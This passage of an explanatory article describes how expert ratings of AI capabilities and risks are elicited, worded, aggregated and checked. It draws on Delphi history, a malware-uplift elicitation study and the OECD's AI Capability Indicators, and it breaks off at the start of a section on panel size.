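# Expert Ratings of AI Capabilities and Safety: How They Are Elicited, Combined and Checked

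## What an expert rating of an AI system is, and when one is needed

An expert rating of an AI system is a specialist's judgement, given on a fixed scale, of what the system can do or how safe it is. The scale may consist of probabilities, levels, grades, or just yes and no. Companies, regulators and researchers collect these ratings when no test can settle the matter. A planned procedure for collecting them is called expert elicitation, also known as structured expert judgement. The practice is much older than modern AI, and AI researchers have taken most of their methods from military planners, reactor engineers and volcanologists.

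In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with help from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The probability was 25% without a model. The experts' answers implied that it rose to 30–35% with the leading models of late 2024 (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which have all since been superseded.

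Only one of the three inputs to that result came from the experts. The 25% is a baseline, meaning the value of a quantity without the AI system. Professional forecasters had estimated it in another study, and Murray and colleagues gave it to the experts as a starting point. The models' abilities were measured on Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems are scored) made up of hacking puzzles. American and British government testers had found that the models solved most of the puzzles that the fastest human team had finished within 32 minutes, and few harder ones. The experts then estimated, without anyone having observed a criminal group at work, how much a model that can solve puzzles of a given difficulty would help such a group. The resulting gain of 5 to 10 percentage points is the uplift, the amount by which access to an AI system raises someone's chance of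 success at a task.

The 30–35% malware figure is an opinion in the sense used by Dalkey (1969) in *The Delphi Method*, which sorts the material that goes into decisions by the evidence behind it. Dalkey called well-confirmed assertions knowledge and assertions with little or no evidence speculation. Opinion is the broad area in between, where there is some basis for belief but not enough for knowledge. He added that any opinion, even an expert's, has a reasonable chance of being false, which is easy to forget when it is given as a percentage.

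### Four forms of rating

The malware figure is a probability of harm. Ratings of AI also take three other forms, and the table gives an invented question for each.

| Form | Example question | Answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do a task | Can an AI agent prepare a small firm's tax return without help? | Yes or no, or a probability | Running the system on the task |
| Level on a scale | Which of five levels of independence has this model reached in software work? | A level | Testing, once raters agree what each level requires |
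| Probability or severity of a harm | How likely is a criminal group to succeed with this model, and how much damage would it do? | A probability, or a quantity such as deaths or dollars | Records of many attempts, often too late to be useful |
| Grade for a developer's safety practices | How well does this company guard against misuse of its models? | A letter or a score | Company documents, in part |

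A level or grade, such as "Level 3", is meaningless without a rubric, a written description of what each point on the scale means. A probability can be understood without one, but raters still need to know exactly which event it refers to.

Experts should rate probability and severity separately. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, illustrates this with H5N1 bird flu, which greatly concerned experts. A 10% chance that the virus would come to spread efficiently, combined with an expected death rate of 15% among cases, is reason enough for concern, but people who saw that concern could easily conclude that a pandemic was likely. A rater who has only a single scale for "risk" must combine the two numbers, and the reader can't recover them.

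Separate estimates can also be multiplied together. Murray and colleagues placed the malware question within a scenario described by six numbers: the number of criminal groups, the attempts they make in a year, the chances of succeeding at phishing, at malware and at the final objective, and the damage per successful attack. Expected yearly damage is roughly the product of the six. If a model raises the chance of success at the malware step from 25% to 30–35% and changes nothing else, expected damage grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. If it also improves the phishing step in the same proportion, the factor becomes roughly 1.4 to 2. A modest uplift on one step can therefore matter a good deal if the other five numbers are sound.

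Grades for safety practices, unlike other expert ratings, contain a value judgement. Whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release is a factual question, but how much that testing should offset, say, weak protection for whistleblowers depends on what the graders care about. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a critical review of expert judgement in safety engineering, Rae and Alexander (2017) argue that analysts need to clearly separate expert estimates from value judgements. This is hard to do with a grade because it combines the two.

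### Ratings, forecasts and measurements

A measurement comes from a procedure that gives about the same result no matter who carries it out. A benchmark score is one example, since anyone who tests the same model on Cybench's 40 tasks under the same conditions should find that it solves a similar number.

A rating of the present estimates something that is already true but that nobody has measured. Rae and Alexander compare estimating risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. The guess is subjective and the true number may never be known, but it exists, so some guesses are better than others. If the jar holds 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. A rater who offers a range of 240 to 260 is more certain than one who offers 200 to 300. Certainty is desirable only if the rater is well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events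 happen. For example, ranges that a rater is 90% sure of should contain the truth nine times in ten.

A forecast, unlike a rating of an existing system, is about something that has not happened yet. Whether AI agents will be able to run a small company in 2030 depends on models that do not exist today, and also on money, regulation and luck, so someone who knows current systems well may still forecast badly. A loosely worded question can easily blur this distinction. "Could AI do this job?" may refer to this year's models or to any model that anyone will ever build, and raters who read it differently will give different answers.

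The malware rating is mostly a rating of the present under hypothetical conditions, although it looks like a forecast. It concerns a group that has already succeeded at phishing and has full access to the model's capabilities. In principle, researchers could measure the answer by giving the model to many groups, withholding it from many others and counting the successes. Murray and colleagues recommend such experiments, known as uplift studies, as a more direct source of evidence. Researchers cannot run such a trial with real criminals and real corporate networks, so they must use volunteers in an artificial setting or ask for judgements.

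A single outcome cannot show that a probability estimate was wrong. If experts give a group a 30% chance of success and it succeeds, they may still have been right. Checking whether events that a rater calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time requires a long series of ratings with known outcomes.

### Why organisations ask experts, and when they should not

Benchmarks are narrow, and nobody can tell from a score alone what it means outside the test. Several experts in the malware exercise objected that hacking puzzles are isolated challenges, whereas real malware work involves many connected problems at once. Murray and colleagues found no cybersecurity benchmark at the time that linked particular scores to a concrete threat, such as a model being able to carry out a ransomware attack by itself. They also criticize the system card for o1, the safety document OpenAI published with the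 model, for reporting many measurements of biological capability without translating them into real-world risk.

Some harms, such as a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, have also never happened, so there is no record to learn from. The US Department of Energy faced a similar difficulty when it needed a probability of volcanic events for its licence application for a nuclear waste repository. It used expert elicitation because no one could run an experiment to find that probability.

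The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* in November 2024. According to the guidance, elicitation is worthwhile when there is a decision to make or a decision model to build, the available information is sparse or open to conflicting readings, and the benefit justifies the cost. Staff who can collect data should do that instead, and they should not choose elicitation merely to save money, since doing it properly takes considerable time and resources. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly warns in a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for doing the science. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind that talk, Morgan reserves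 it for cases where even the best research cannot support a decision in time.

For AI, these conditions rule out many ratings that people might want to collect. To find out whether a released model can do a harmless task that someone could set up in an afternoon, the organiser should run the model on it. Ratings are more useful when the task is dangerous or very expensive to stage, when the harm depends on how people would use the system, or when the system does not exist yet.

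Unfortunately, experts also have the least to go on in these cases. Rae and Alexander identify three advantages that an expert might have: information that others lack, an understanding of the causes at work, and skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, have the third. All three advantages are weakest where relevant history is short and the causes are poorly understood. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only for well understood, local causal mechanisms. By that standard, a security specialist's view of one step in a malware attack is worth more than anybody's view of how humanity might lose control of AI, and a reader should not give the two equal weight just because both are expressed as numbers in the same format.

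### Where the methods come from

The best-known method began at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND wanted to know how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey put this question to seven experts, four of them economists, in the early 1950s. The experts' first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360.

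This procedure became the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over repeated rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. In 1968 Dalkey tested it on students, using almanac-type questions with known answers. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. But students answering almanac questions are poor substitutes for specialists facing an open problem. A later RAND report, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended more rigorous questionnaires instead.

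Reactor engineers took up expert judgement because serious accidents were too rare for statistical estimates. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, Norman Rasmussen's team documented every step so that other scientists could review it, which let them see how widely the experts differed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later used expert elicitation to estimate how severe accidents would progress and how often coolant loss and human error would occur. It defines the aim as representing the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, which may be wrong.

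Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* emphasised checking the experts themselves. Cooke's method includes seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, and gives more weight in the combined result to raters who do better on them (performance weighting). Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies since 2006 and attribute nearly all the method's applications to this built-in check. Those applications have included volcanic hazard on Montserrat and the burden of food-borne disease. Even so, according to Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* (2016), expert judgement long remained "something of an embarrassment" that scientists used constantly and preferred not to discuss.

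Early exercises in AI covered broad effects. *US primary care in 2029*, a Delphi survey from 2020, covered machine learning's effects on family medicine, and its panel did not rate any particular system. Murray and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025 and found very little work on expert elicitation for AI risk. A 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues used forecasters, but it measured the effect on society only indirectly, through the chance that AI would appear among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. Another 2024 paper, by Goemans and colleagues, treated expert input as one kind of evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

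The malware exercise followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which descends from Delphi. Raters estimate privately, discuss their answers and revise them privately, and the organiser then averages the revised estimates. Aggregation means turning many ratings into one, either by calculation or by agreement in discussion.

### Two ways to fail

Raters sometimes interpret the same question differently. NRC staff described this as a common problem in past elicitations, and a careful organiser can take steps in advance to reduce it. In the malware exercise, Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Others filled gaps in the wording with their own assumptions, such as whether a model that "can solve" a puzzle does so once or every time. For the easiest puzzle, one panellist first put the attackers' chance of success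 at 75%, while the other six gave between 25% and 35%. After discussion, that panellist lowered the estimate to 30%. A drop that large probably reflects a change in how the panellist understood the question more than a change of mind about malware.

Raters may also understand the question and still get the answer wrong. They may lack evidence or share a mistaken picture of how criminals work. They may also be subject to anchoring, in which a number or example seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it. The 25% baseline is an obvious possible anchor, since every expert saw it before answering. Clearer wording does not fix these errors, but better evidence or different raters might.

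The numbers alone often do not show which failure has occurred, so it helps to ask raters to explain each estimate in writing. Rae and Alexander treat wide disagreement among experts as a strong sign of inaccuracy, since people who give very different answers to the same question cannot all be right, but this holds only if they did answer the same question. Agreement is even weaker evidence, because a panel can converge on a shared mistake. The estimates of RAND's seven experts differed by a factor of a hundred at first and by a factor of about two at the end, but no one has ever been able to check whether they had moved closer to the correct number of bombs.

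## Writing the question and the scale

In a well-documented case from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), experts interpreted the same questions differently. The OECD advises its member countries on economic and education policy, and its analysts wanted to tell education and labour ministries how AI compares with human skills. Benchmarks were of limited use because they missed some skills that matter for people and often gave no human score for comparison. So in 2016 the analysts took a test written for people and asked computer scientists whether AI could answer its questions.

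They used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies), which measures literacy and numeracy. In the easy literacy questions, people find a piece of information in a short text, and in the harder ones they work through longer passages. The numeracy questions use words and pictures to present mathematics in everyday situations.

### The adult-skills ratings

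Baret, Révai and colleagues describe a two-day meeting in 2016 where experts discussed a survey's 113 questions and rated AI's ability to answer each one as Yes, No or Maybe. The experts first had to agree on what "ability" meant, since there might be no off-the-shelf system for the task. They decided to imagine a development team that knew what types of questions the test contained and had one year and USD 1 million to build a system, using only techniques that researchers had already described.

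These assumptions made a vague question more definite, but they also meant that the experts were rating a system nobody planned to build. A Yes meant that a team could build a working system, which no one could check by running a model. Each expert also had to imagine the system, with little guidance from the instruction.

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with the same instruction, but this time the experts filled in a questionnaire separately before meeting online. It ran a second follow-up in 2022 with revised instructions. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023) took the majority opinion on each question as the panel's answer. On that basis, AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016, and the experts largely agreed. The report attributes the gain to pre-trained language models such as GPT. It places AI's literacy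 close to that of adults at Level 3 of the survey's scale, and 90% of adults in participating OECD countries are at or below that level.

The figure for numeracy was about two-thirds, and the experts disagreed widely. The assessment ended in mid-2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

### Narrow and general readings

The experts split over numeracy because the question could be read in two ways. Some imagined a separate narrow solution for each test item. Others imagined one general system that could reason mathematically and handle any PIAAC-type question, and they gave lower ratings.

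In an invented example, one item shows two supermarket price labels and asks which packet is cheaper per kilogram. An expert with the narrow reading imagines a team spending a year teaching a system to read price labels and divide, and answers Yes. An expert with the general reading imagines a single system that must also handle a bus timetable, a bar chart and a floor plan, including ones its builders never saw. In 2021 that expert could reasonably answer No. The two experts may hold the same view of what AI could do at the time.

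The reasons experts wrote for their ratings support this explanation. Baret and colleagues report that the numeracy ratings diverged, but that the reasons and the later discussion showed overall agreement about what AI could do. The written reasons are stronger evidence than the discussion because the experts gave them in the questionnaire, before they met.

The problem probably didn't affect the literacy ratings because both readings led to the same answer. One kind of system, the pre-trained language model, already handled most questions about text, so it mattered little whether an expert imagined one system or many. A badly worded question can therefore work well for years and then fail when raters apply it to a subject where the readings lead to different answers.

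The majority rule also hid how much the numeracy result depended on who was on the panel. If eleven experts agree completely about the technology, but six read an item narrowly and answer Yes while five read it generally and answer No, the item counts as solvable. Replacing one narrow reader with a general reader makes it count as unsolvable, although AI has not changed. The "two-thirds" figure therefore partly measures how many experts of each kind the OECD happened to recruit. It is also a poor guide to progress since 2016. The OECD instead cites its discussion with the experts, which suggested that numeracy capabilities had probably not changed much.

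### Repairing the question

The team rewrote the instructions for its next studies. One was the 2022 follow-up on adult skills, another used the science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, and a third used tasks from occupational exams.

It began by giving the experts a framework document that explained which human skill the test measures, how the test measures that skill (for example, with multiple-choice questions about a short text), what makes a question harder, and how markers score the answers. An expert who has read the document knows what range of questions the imagined system must face.

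The document also included sample questions, ten of them in the PISA study, which showed the format. Many AI systems learn from examples, so an expert could treat the ten items as a sample of the training data and work out what sort of system a team might build from them. The items also limited the task, because the system had to handle questions like these but not every possible science problem.

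Before rating how well an AI system would do on each question, the experts in the PISA study then had to write a short description of one system that would take the whole test. A rater who has committed to one design can't easily switch to a more convenient one partway through. The organisers can also read the descriptions to see which system each expert had in mind.

Finally, the team dropped the budget of USD 1 million, which some experts had called unrealistic for commercial AI projects. In the occupational study, experts could assume any amount of development work as long as it used established techniques. This removed one arbitrary number but left the experts to decide which techniques are established. It probably also raised some ratings, since a team with unlimited money can do more than a team with a million dollars. Each change to the question makes the new ratings harder to compare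 with the old ones, so an organiser who wants to follow a trend should ask some raters the old version and some the new one for at least one round. Readers can then see how much of a change in the ratings comes from the wording.

### Choosing the response scale

In March 2021 the team also reconsidered the answer format, asking a group of computer scientists and survey specialists to compare Yes/No/Maybe, a scale of probabilities, and open-ended answers. The group favoured a scale with the question "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?" and a "Don't know" option. The experts also agreed to write down their reasons.

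A Yes/No/Maybe scale is quick to answer, which matters when there are 113 questions, but a Maybe can mean several things. One rater may choose it because the system would succeed on some attempts and fail on others, another because they know little about the subject, and a third because they think the answer depends on how one reads the question. One of the OECD's analyses counted each Maybe as half a Yes. This is a sensible way to get a number, but it gives the same score to a rater who doesn't know the answer as to one who expects the system to succeed half the time.

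The confidence scale replaces "Maybe" with degrees of confidence, and "Don't know" lets a language specialist skip a question about robots without distorting the average. But a rating of 60% could still mean either that the system would get the task right six times in ten, or that the rater is 60% sure it could do the task at all. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system needs to know whether the system is unreliable or the expert is unsure. Asking how many of 100 attempts would succeed, and then how sure the rater is of that number, separates the two. This takes longer, and the OECD's experts already found the questionnaire long.

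Written reasons can't be averaged, but the OECD team used them to prepare its group discussions. Without them, the team would probably not have suspected that the experts who disagreed about numeracy agreed about AI.

Raters can also compare two pieces of work without using a scale. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2025 test in which expert graders compared AI output with human work on precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations. The graders judged the leading system's output to be as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. With this method, raters don't have to imagine a system or decide in the abstract what counts as good enough. However, it requires finished work, so it can't be used for future systems or for tasks too dangerous to stage.

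### What better wording could not fix

After the changes, the experts' comments showed that they understood the task better, but their ratings improved much less. Between the 2016 and 2021–22 ratings, agreement rose for literacy but not for numeracy, and ratings varied considerably in every follow-up study. In most cases the team could identify a general consensus, but only by considering the experts' reasons and discussions along with their ratings.

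Baret and colleagues give two explanations. The instructions may still have lacked detail, but experts facing a long questionnaire will read only so much preparatory material. The experts also knew different things. A language specialist may not know about recent advances in computer vision, and so may underrate AI on a question with a picture. Rewording the question can't supply that knowledge, but experts can gain it by swapping references at a meeting. At the meetings, the experts often explained how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the questionnaire to do so, so the recorded ratings understate the agreement the group reached.

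The team also noticed that the experts repeatedly cited benchmark results to justify their ratings. If the ratings were largely second-hand reports of benchmarks, the OECD could collect the benchmarks itself. Repeating the surveys every few years would also have been expensive, especially with a large panel. The project therefore turned to direct measures of AI performance and kept expert judgement for areas that lacked them.

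This decision was reasonable and fits the NRC's advice to collect data where possible, but it did not solve the problem of wording. Someone still had to decide what a set of benchmark scores means for a policy maker, and the OECD gave that job to experts with a new scale.

### The AI Capability Indicators

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published as a beta version in June 2025, rate AI on nine human abilities, each with its own scale from 1 to 5. The OECD says it left a draft scale for consciousness out of the release. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at Level 5 AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are qualitatively different, so a system does not move up just by doing the same things faster.

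According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped to write the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts judged whether existing benchmarks, which cover much of language and vision, measure the intended ability and which level a result supports. They relied on their own judgement for abilities that lack formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction. They also estimated what the highest levels would involve, which current tests mostly do not reach.

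The ratings date from November 2024. The table gives each one together with the kind of system that the OECD had in mind.

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, just over the threshold |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, for their memory; social robots such as Sony's AIBO, for their physical presence |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, in narrow areas such as logistics planning |
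| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

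No single system earned all nine ratings. Language models reached Level 3 in language but only Level 2 in creativity, where AlphaZero determined the rating. In problem solving, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* places language models at Level 1, below symbolic AI. Each rating therefore describes the best that any kind of AI could do in that area, and a reader who takes the nine ratings as the profile of one system will overestimate that system. The choice that split the numeracy panel, between many specialised systems and one general system, also affects how the results are read. The OECD states that the scales cover all types of AI, but a table of nine ratings is easier to share than the explanation that goes with it.

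The definition of a level also varies within the OECD's framework. *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level's description. The chapter on constructing the framework says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although any specific system may lack some. The difference matters for language models, which met most of the Level 3 description for language but reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along. A rater would put them at Level 3 if the rule is "most" and at Level 2 if it is "all".

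Levels are not comparable between scales either. Language models stop inventing facts, known as hallucination, at Level 5 of the knowledge scale, whereas critical evaluation of knowledge is expected at Level 3 of the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The OECD acknowledges these inconsistencies and says it may need to harmonise the scales.

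All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The writers put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it could not yet do at the upper ones, so the state of the art was bound to fall near the middle. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how far AI has come in creativity compared with vision. They are more useful as a baseline for measuring later change, if someone rates AI systems again.

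### How quickly ratings go out of date

The OECD's ratings were seven months old when it published them, so they left out the "reasoning" models released in the meantime, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The OECD said the next edition would rate these models and promised an update for early 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, to cover abilities that public benchmarks miss.

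In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues used the November 2024 ratings, unchanged, as the starting point for four scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 resembles the best systems of 2025 and receives the same nine ratings that the experts gave in November 2024. Yet the paper reports that in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and in the finals of the top university programming contest. The problem-solving rating was probably partly out of date when the scenarios used it, and a five-level scale is probably also partly too coarse to show a change of that size.

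A May 2026 paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, then compared the ratings with the demands of different occupations. The smaller the gap between what AI can do and what a job requires, the more exposed the job. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but LPL's chief economist sees potential* (2026) reports that bookkeepers, billing clerks and data entry workers score at or near zero, meaning little or no gap. It adds that if AI's cognitive ratings rose by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work, into computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The results for whole professions therefore depend on whether the experts choose a 2 or a 3, and the language rating was already borderline in 2024.

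The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators current as one of the team's two priorities for 2026. As of June 2026, though, the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed the exposure measure as its newest output and no new edition of the ratings. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would have grown about sixfold in the eighteen months between the ratings and the exposure measure.

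Other expert assessments also go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review backed by 30 countries. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the team behind it explains that reasoning models were new when the 2025 edition came out and had since become everyday tools. The team now also publishes shorter updates between editions. An organiser who can't update often can at least print the date and the systems rated next to every number, and decide in advance what will trigger a new round, such as the release of a new type of model.

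Even an up-to-date rating on these scales would not show whether a particular product is fit for a particular job. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* says that the indicators are too broad for evaluating specific applications. An organiser who wants to evaluate a specific application needs to ask a narrower question.

### A checklist for the question

Most of the problems in the cases so far come from five points that a question's wording can leave open. For each point, the middle column lists interpretations that raters have adopted or easily could.

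| Point to settle | Readings if it is left open | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | One system per task, one system for everything, or the best of any kind | A named model, or a rule for picking one |
| What access | The product as sold, the product after a year of further development, or a model without its safeguards | Tools, preparation, budget and human help |
| One attempt or many | It succeeds once in many tries, or every time | The number of attempts, and whether one success is enough |
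| What counts as success | Most of the task or all of it; as good as an average person or an expert | A result that two judges would score the same way |
| By when | Today, after the imagined year of development, or ever | A calendar date |

The time frame is easy to overlook in a question about current AI. The OECD's adult-skills instruction referred to current techniques but allowed a year of development, so an expert answering in 2021 was describing a system that could have existed in 2022 at the earliest.

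Before sending out the questions, the organiser should test them on two or three people who did not help write them. These testers should describe the system they have in mind and say what would change their answer. Asking them only whether the wording is clear isn't enough, since each of the OECD's experts could have found it clear and still pictured a different system. If the testers' descriptions differ in a way that would change the rating, the question needs another draft.

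Take the question "Will AI be able to do a bookkeeper's job?" It leaves all five points open. A better version might read:

> Consider the most capable AI model that any company sells to the general public on 31 December 2027, used as sold and without extra training. For each of 100 shops with about ten employees, an accountant gives the model one month of bank statements, invoices and receipts, access to a standard bookkeeping program and one page of instructions. The model makes one attempt per shop, and nobody helps it. For how many of the 100 shops will a second accountant find no error larger than USD 50 in the finished books? Give your best estimate, then a low and a high number that you are 90% sure the true answer lies between. If you don't know enough to answer, say so.

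The estimate describes the model's reliability and the range describes the rater's uncertainty, so a rater no longer has to combine both in one percentage. The organiser chooses the USD 50 limit, and that choice will affect the answers, perhaps a lot. The organiser should base it on the decision at hand, for instance on how large an error a shop owner or a tax office would tolerate.

The new question is also much narrower than the old one. Bookkeepers also chase late payments and ask the owner about receipts that make no sense, and an estimate of 95 shops out of 100 covers neither task. An organiser who cares about the whole job needs several such questions, but must keep the list short enough for busy experts to finish. The advantage of the new question is that anyone with 100 sets of accounts and two accountants can find out in January 2028 which raters were right.

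## Choosing and recruiting the raters

To rate the bookkeeping question well, a person needs to know what goes wrong in a small shop's accounts and how AI models behave over a month of invoices. Few people know both. The shortage is worse for dangerous subjects, where a question may combine machine learning with virology or organised crime. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, where participants said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and a field of harm are very rare, but that meaningful estimates depend on them.

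### Who counts as an expert

Rae and Alexander describe two common meanings of "expert", a person whose judgement gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, and a person who makes especially accurate forecasts. An organiser wants accurate raters but can usually check only their credentials, which may have little to do with the question. The "experts" in a 1979 study of risk perception included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, and critics later objected to the choice.

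Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries for their Delphi study of 24 AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria would have excluded a virologist who had never worked on AI, but not a policy analyst with no laboratory experience. For most questions, participants rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. This probably removed some uninformed answers, but it relied on participants judging their own knowledge accurately.

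The most direct solution is to recruit only people with both kinds of knowledge, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does, but it is hard to gather many such people at once. An organiser can also divide the question. In the malware exercise, Murray and colleagues told the panel which puzzle the model could solve, so a security specialist did not need to know what current models can do. The specialist still had to judge how well criminals would use the model, which takes some experience with AI. A third option is a mixed panel whose members can question each other, but this works only if the procedure gives them time to talk.

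### Four kinds of rater

| Rater | Knows best | Often lacks | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researcher | How the systems work, and the published results | How the harm happens in practice; unreleased models | Loyalty to a research approach; funding; the prevailing view in their own community |
| Specialist in the domain of harm | The steps and usual mistakes in, say, growing a virus or running a fraud | What current models can do | Heightened concern about their own field, which also gains money and attention from a large threat |
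| Superforecaster | How often comparable things happen, and how to express doubt as a number | Technical detail | Reliance on past frequencies where there are few or none |
| Staff of the company that built the model | The model, including unpublished tests and failures | Distance from the product; often the domain of harm | Salary, shares and a wish to release; secrecy |

For broad questions, the choice of raters may matter less than the table suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects monthly forecasts about AI's progress and effects, found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts did.

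Accuracy can differ more between groups of raters on narrow technical questions. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, to predict how novices in a laboratory trial would do with and without AI models. The virologists were the least accurate and the superforecasters the most, though the groups were too small for a firm ranking. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with one specific step of a cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues chose domain experts because they thought generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accepted that the experts' probabilities might be less well calibrated.

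Superforecasters are also much easier to recruit. Murphy and colleagues recruited 60 of the 67 they invited, and 280 experts from lists of about 4,000.

Company staff are the hardest group to find a role for. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies predicted much faster progress than their median expert did. Commercial interest or better information could explain the gap, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. An organiser can still use what staff know by asking them to brief the panel on the model and answer the panel's questions, without rating anything. If staff do rate, as in the surveys some companies run before a release, their answers should be reported in a separate column.

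Conflicts of interest arise outside companies too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a panel of three experts who gave estimates for a clinical trial in motor neurone disease. Two of them had helped write the trial's grant application. These two were probably among the best-informed people available, but also had a reason to hope the treatment worked.

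### The OECD's recruitment experiment

After a core group of 10 to 15 experts had done its adult-skills ratings, the OECD tested whether it could recruit a much larger panel for the PISA science questions. Baret and colleagues explain that the team asked the core group for names and searched laboratory web pages and conference lists. This produced 170 experienced computer scientists from 19 countries, 111 men and 59 women. The team also circulated a form through university forums and the core experts, and 19 graduate students responded.

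The first e-mail briefly introduced the project, mentioned who had recommended the recipient, and asked whether they would like to hear more. Only people who said yes received the details. The idea was that someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one.

| Group | Approached | Answered the first e-mail | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recommended by the core group | 119 | 34 | 13 |
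| Experts the team found itself | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 or more | 19 | 15 |
| Total | About 190 | 63 | 33 |

The team offered every graduate student EUR 250. It randomly divided the 44 experienced experts who had answered into four groups of eleven. It offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, a third both, and the fourth nothing.

Completion was highest in the group offered both EUR 800 and co-authorship. More than half of those offered only the money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship, and completion was also low in the group offered nothing. At least 12 of the 18 surveys from experienced experts therefore came from the 22 people promised money. Groups of eleven are too small to show whether adding co-authorship to the money made a difference. Those who finished ranked interest in the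 assessment as their strongest motive and co-authorship as their weakest, but their answers don't explain why others dropped out. Most of those who withdrew mentioned a lack of time or interest.

A personal recommendation may make experts more likely to respond, but the experiment by Baret and colleagues is weak evidence for this. They also credit referrals because 77% of the experts who answered had a recommendation. However, 70% of all the experts on the list had one too, and response rates did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between recommended and other experts.

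Only 18 of the 170 experienced experts, or 11%, completed the survey. At that rate, a panel of 50 would require about 470 names.

### How many raters

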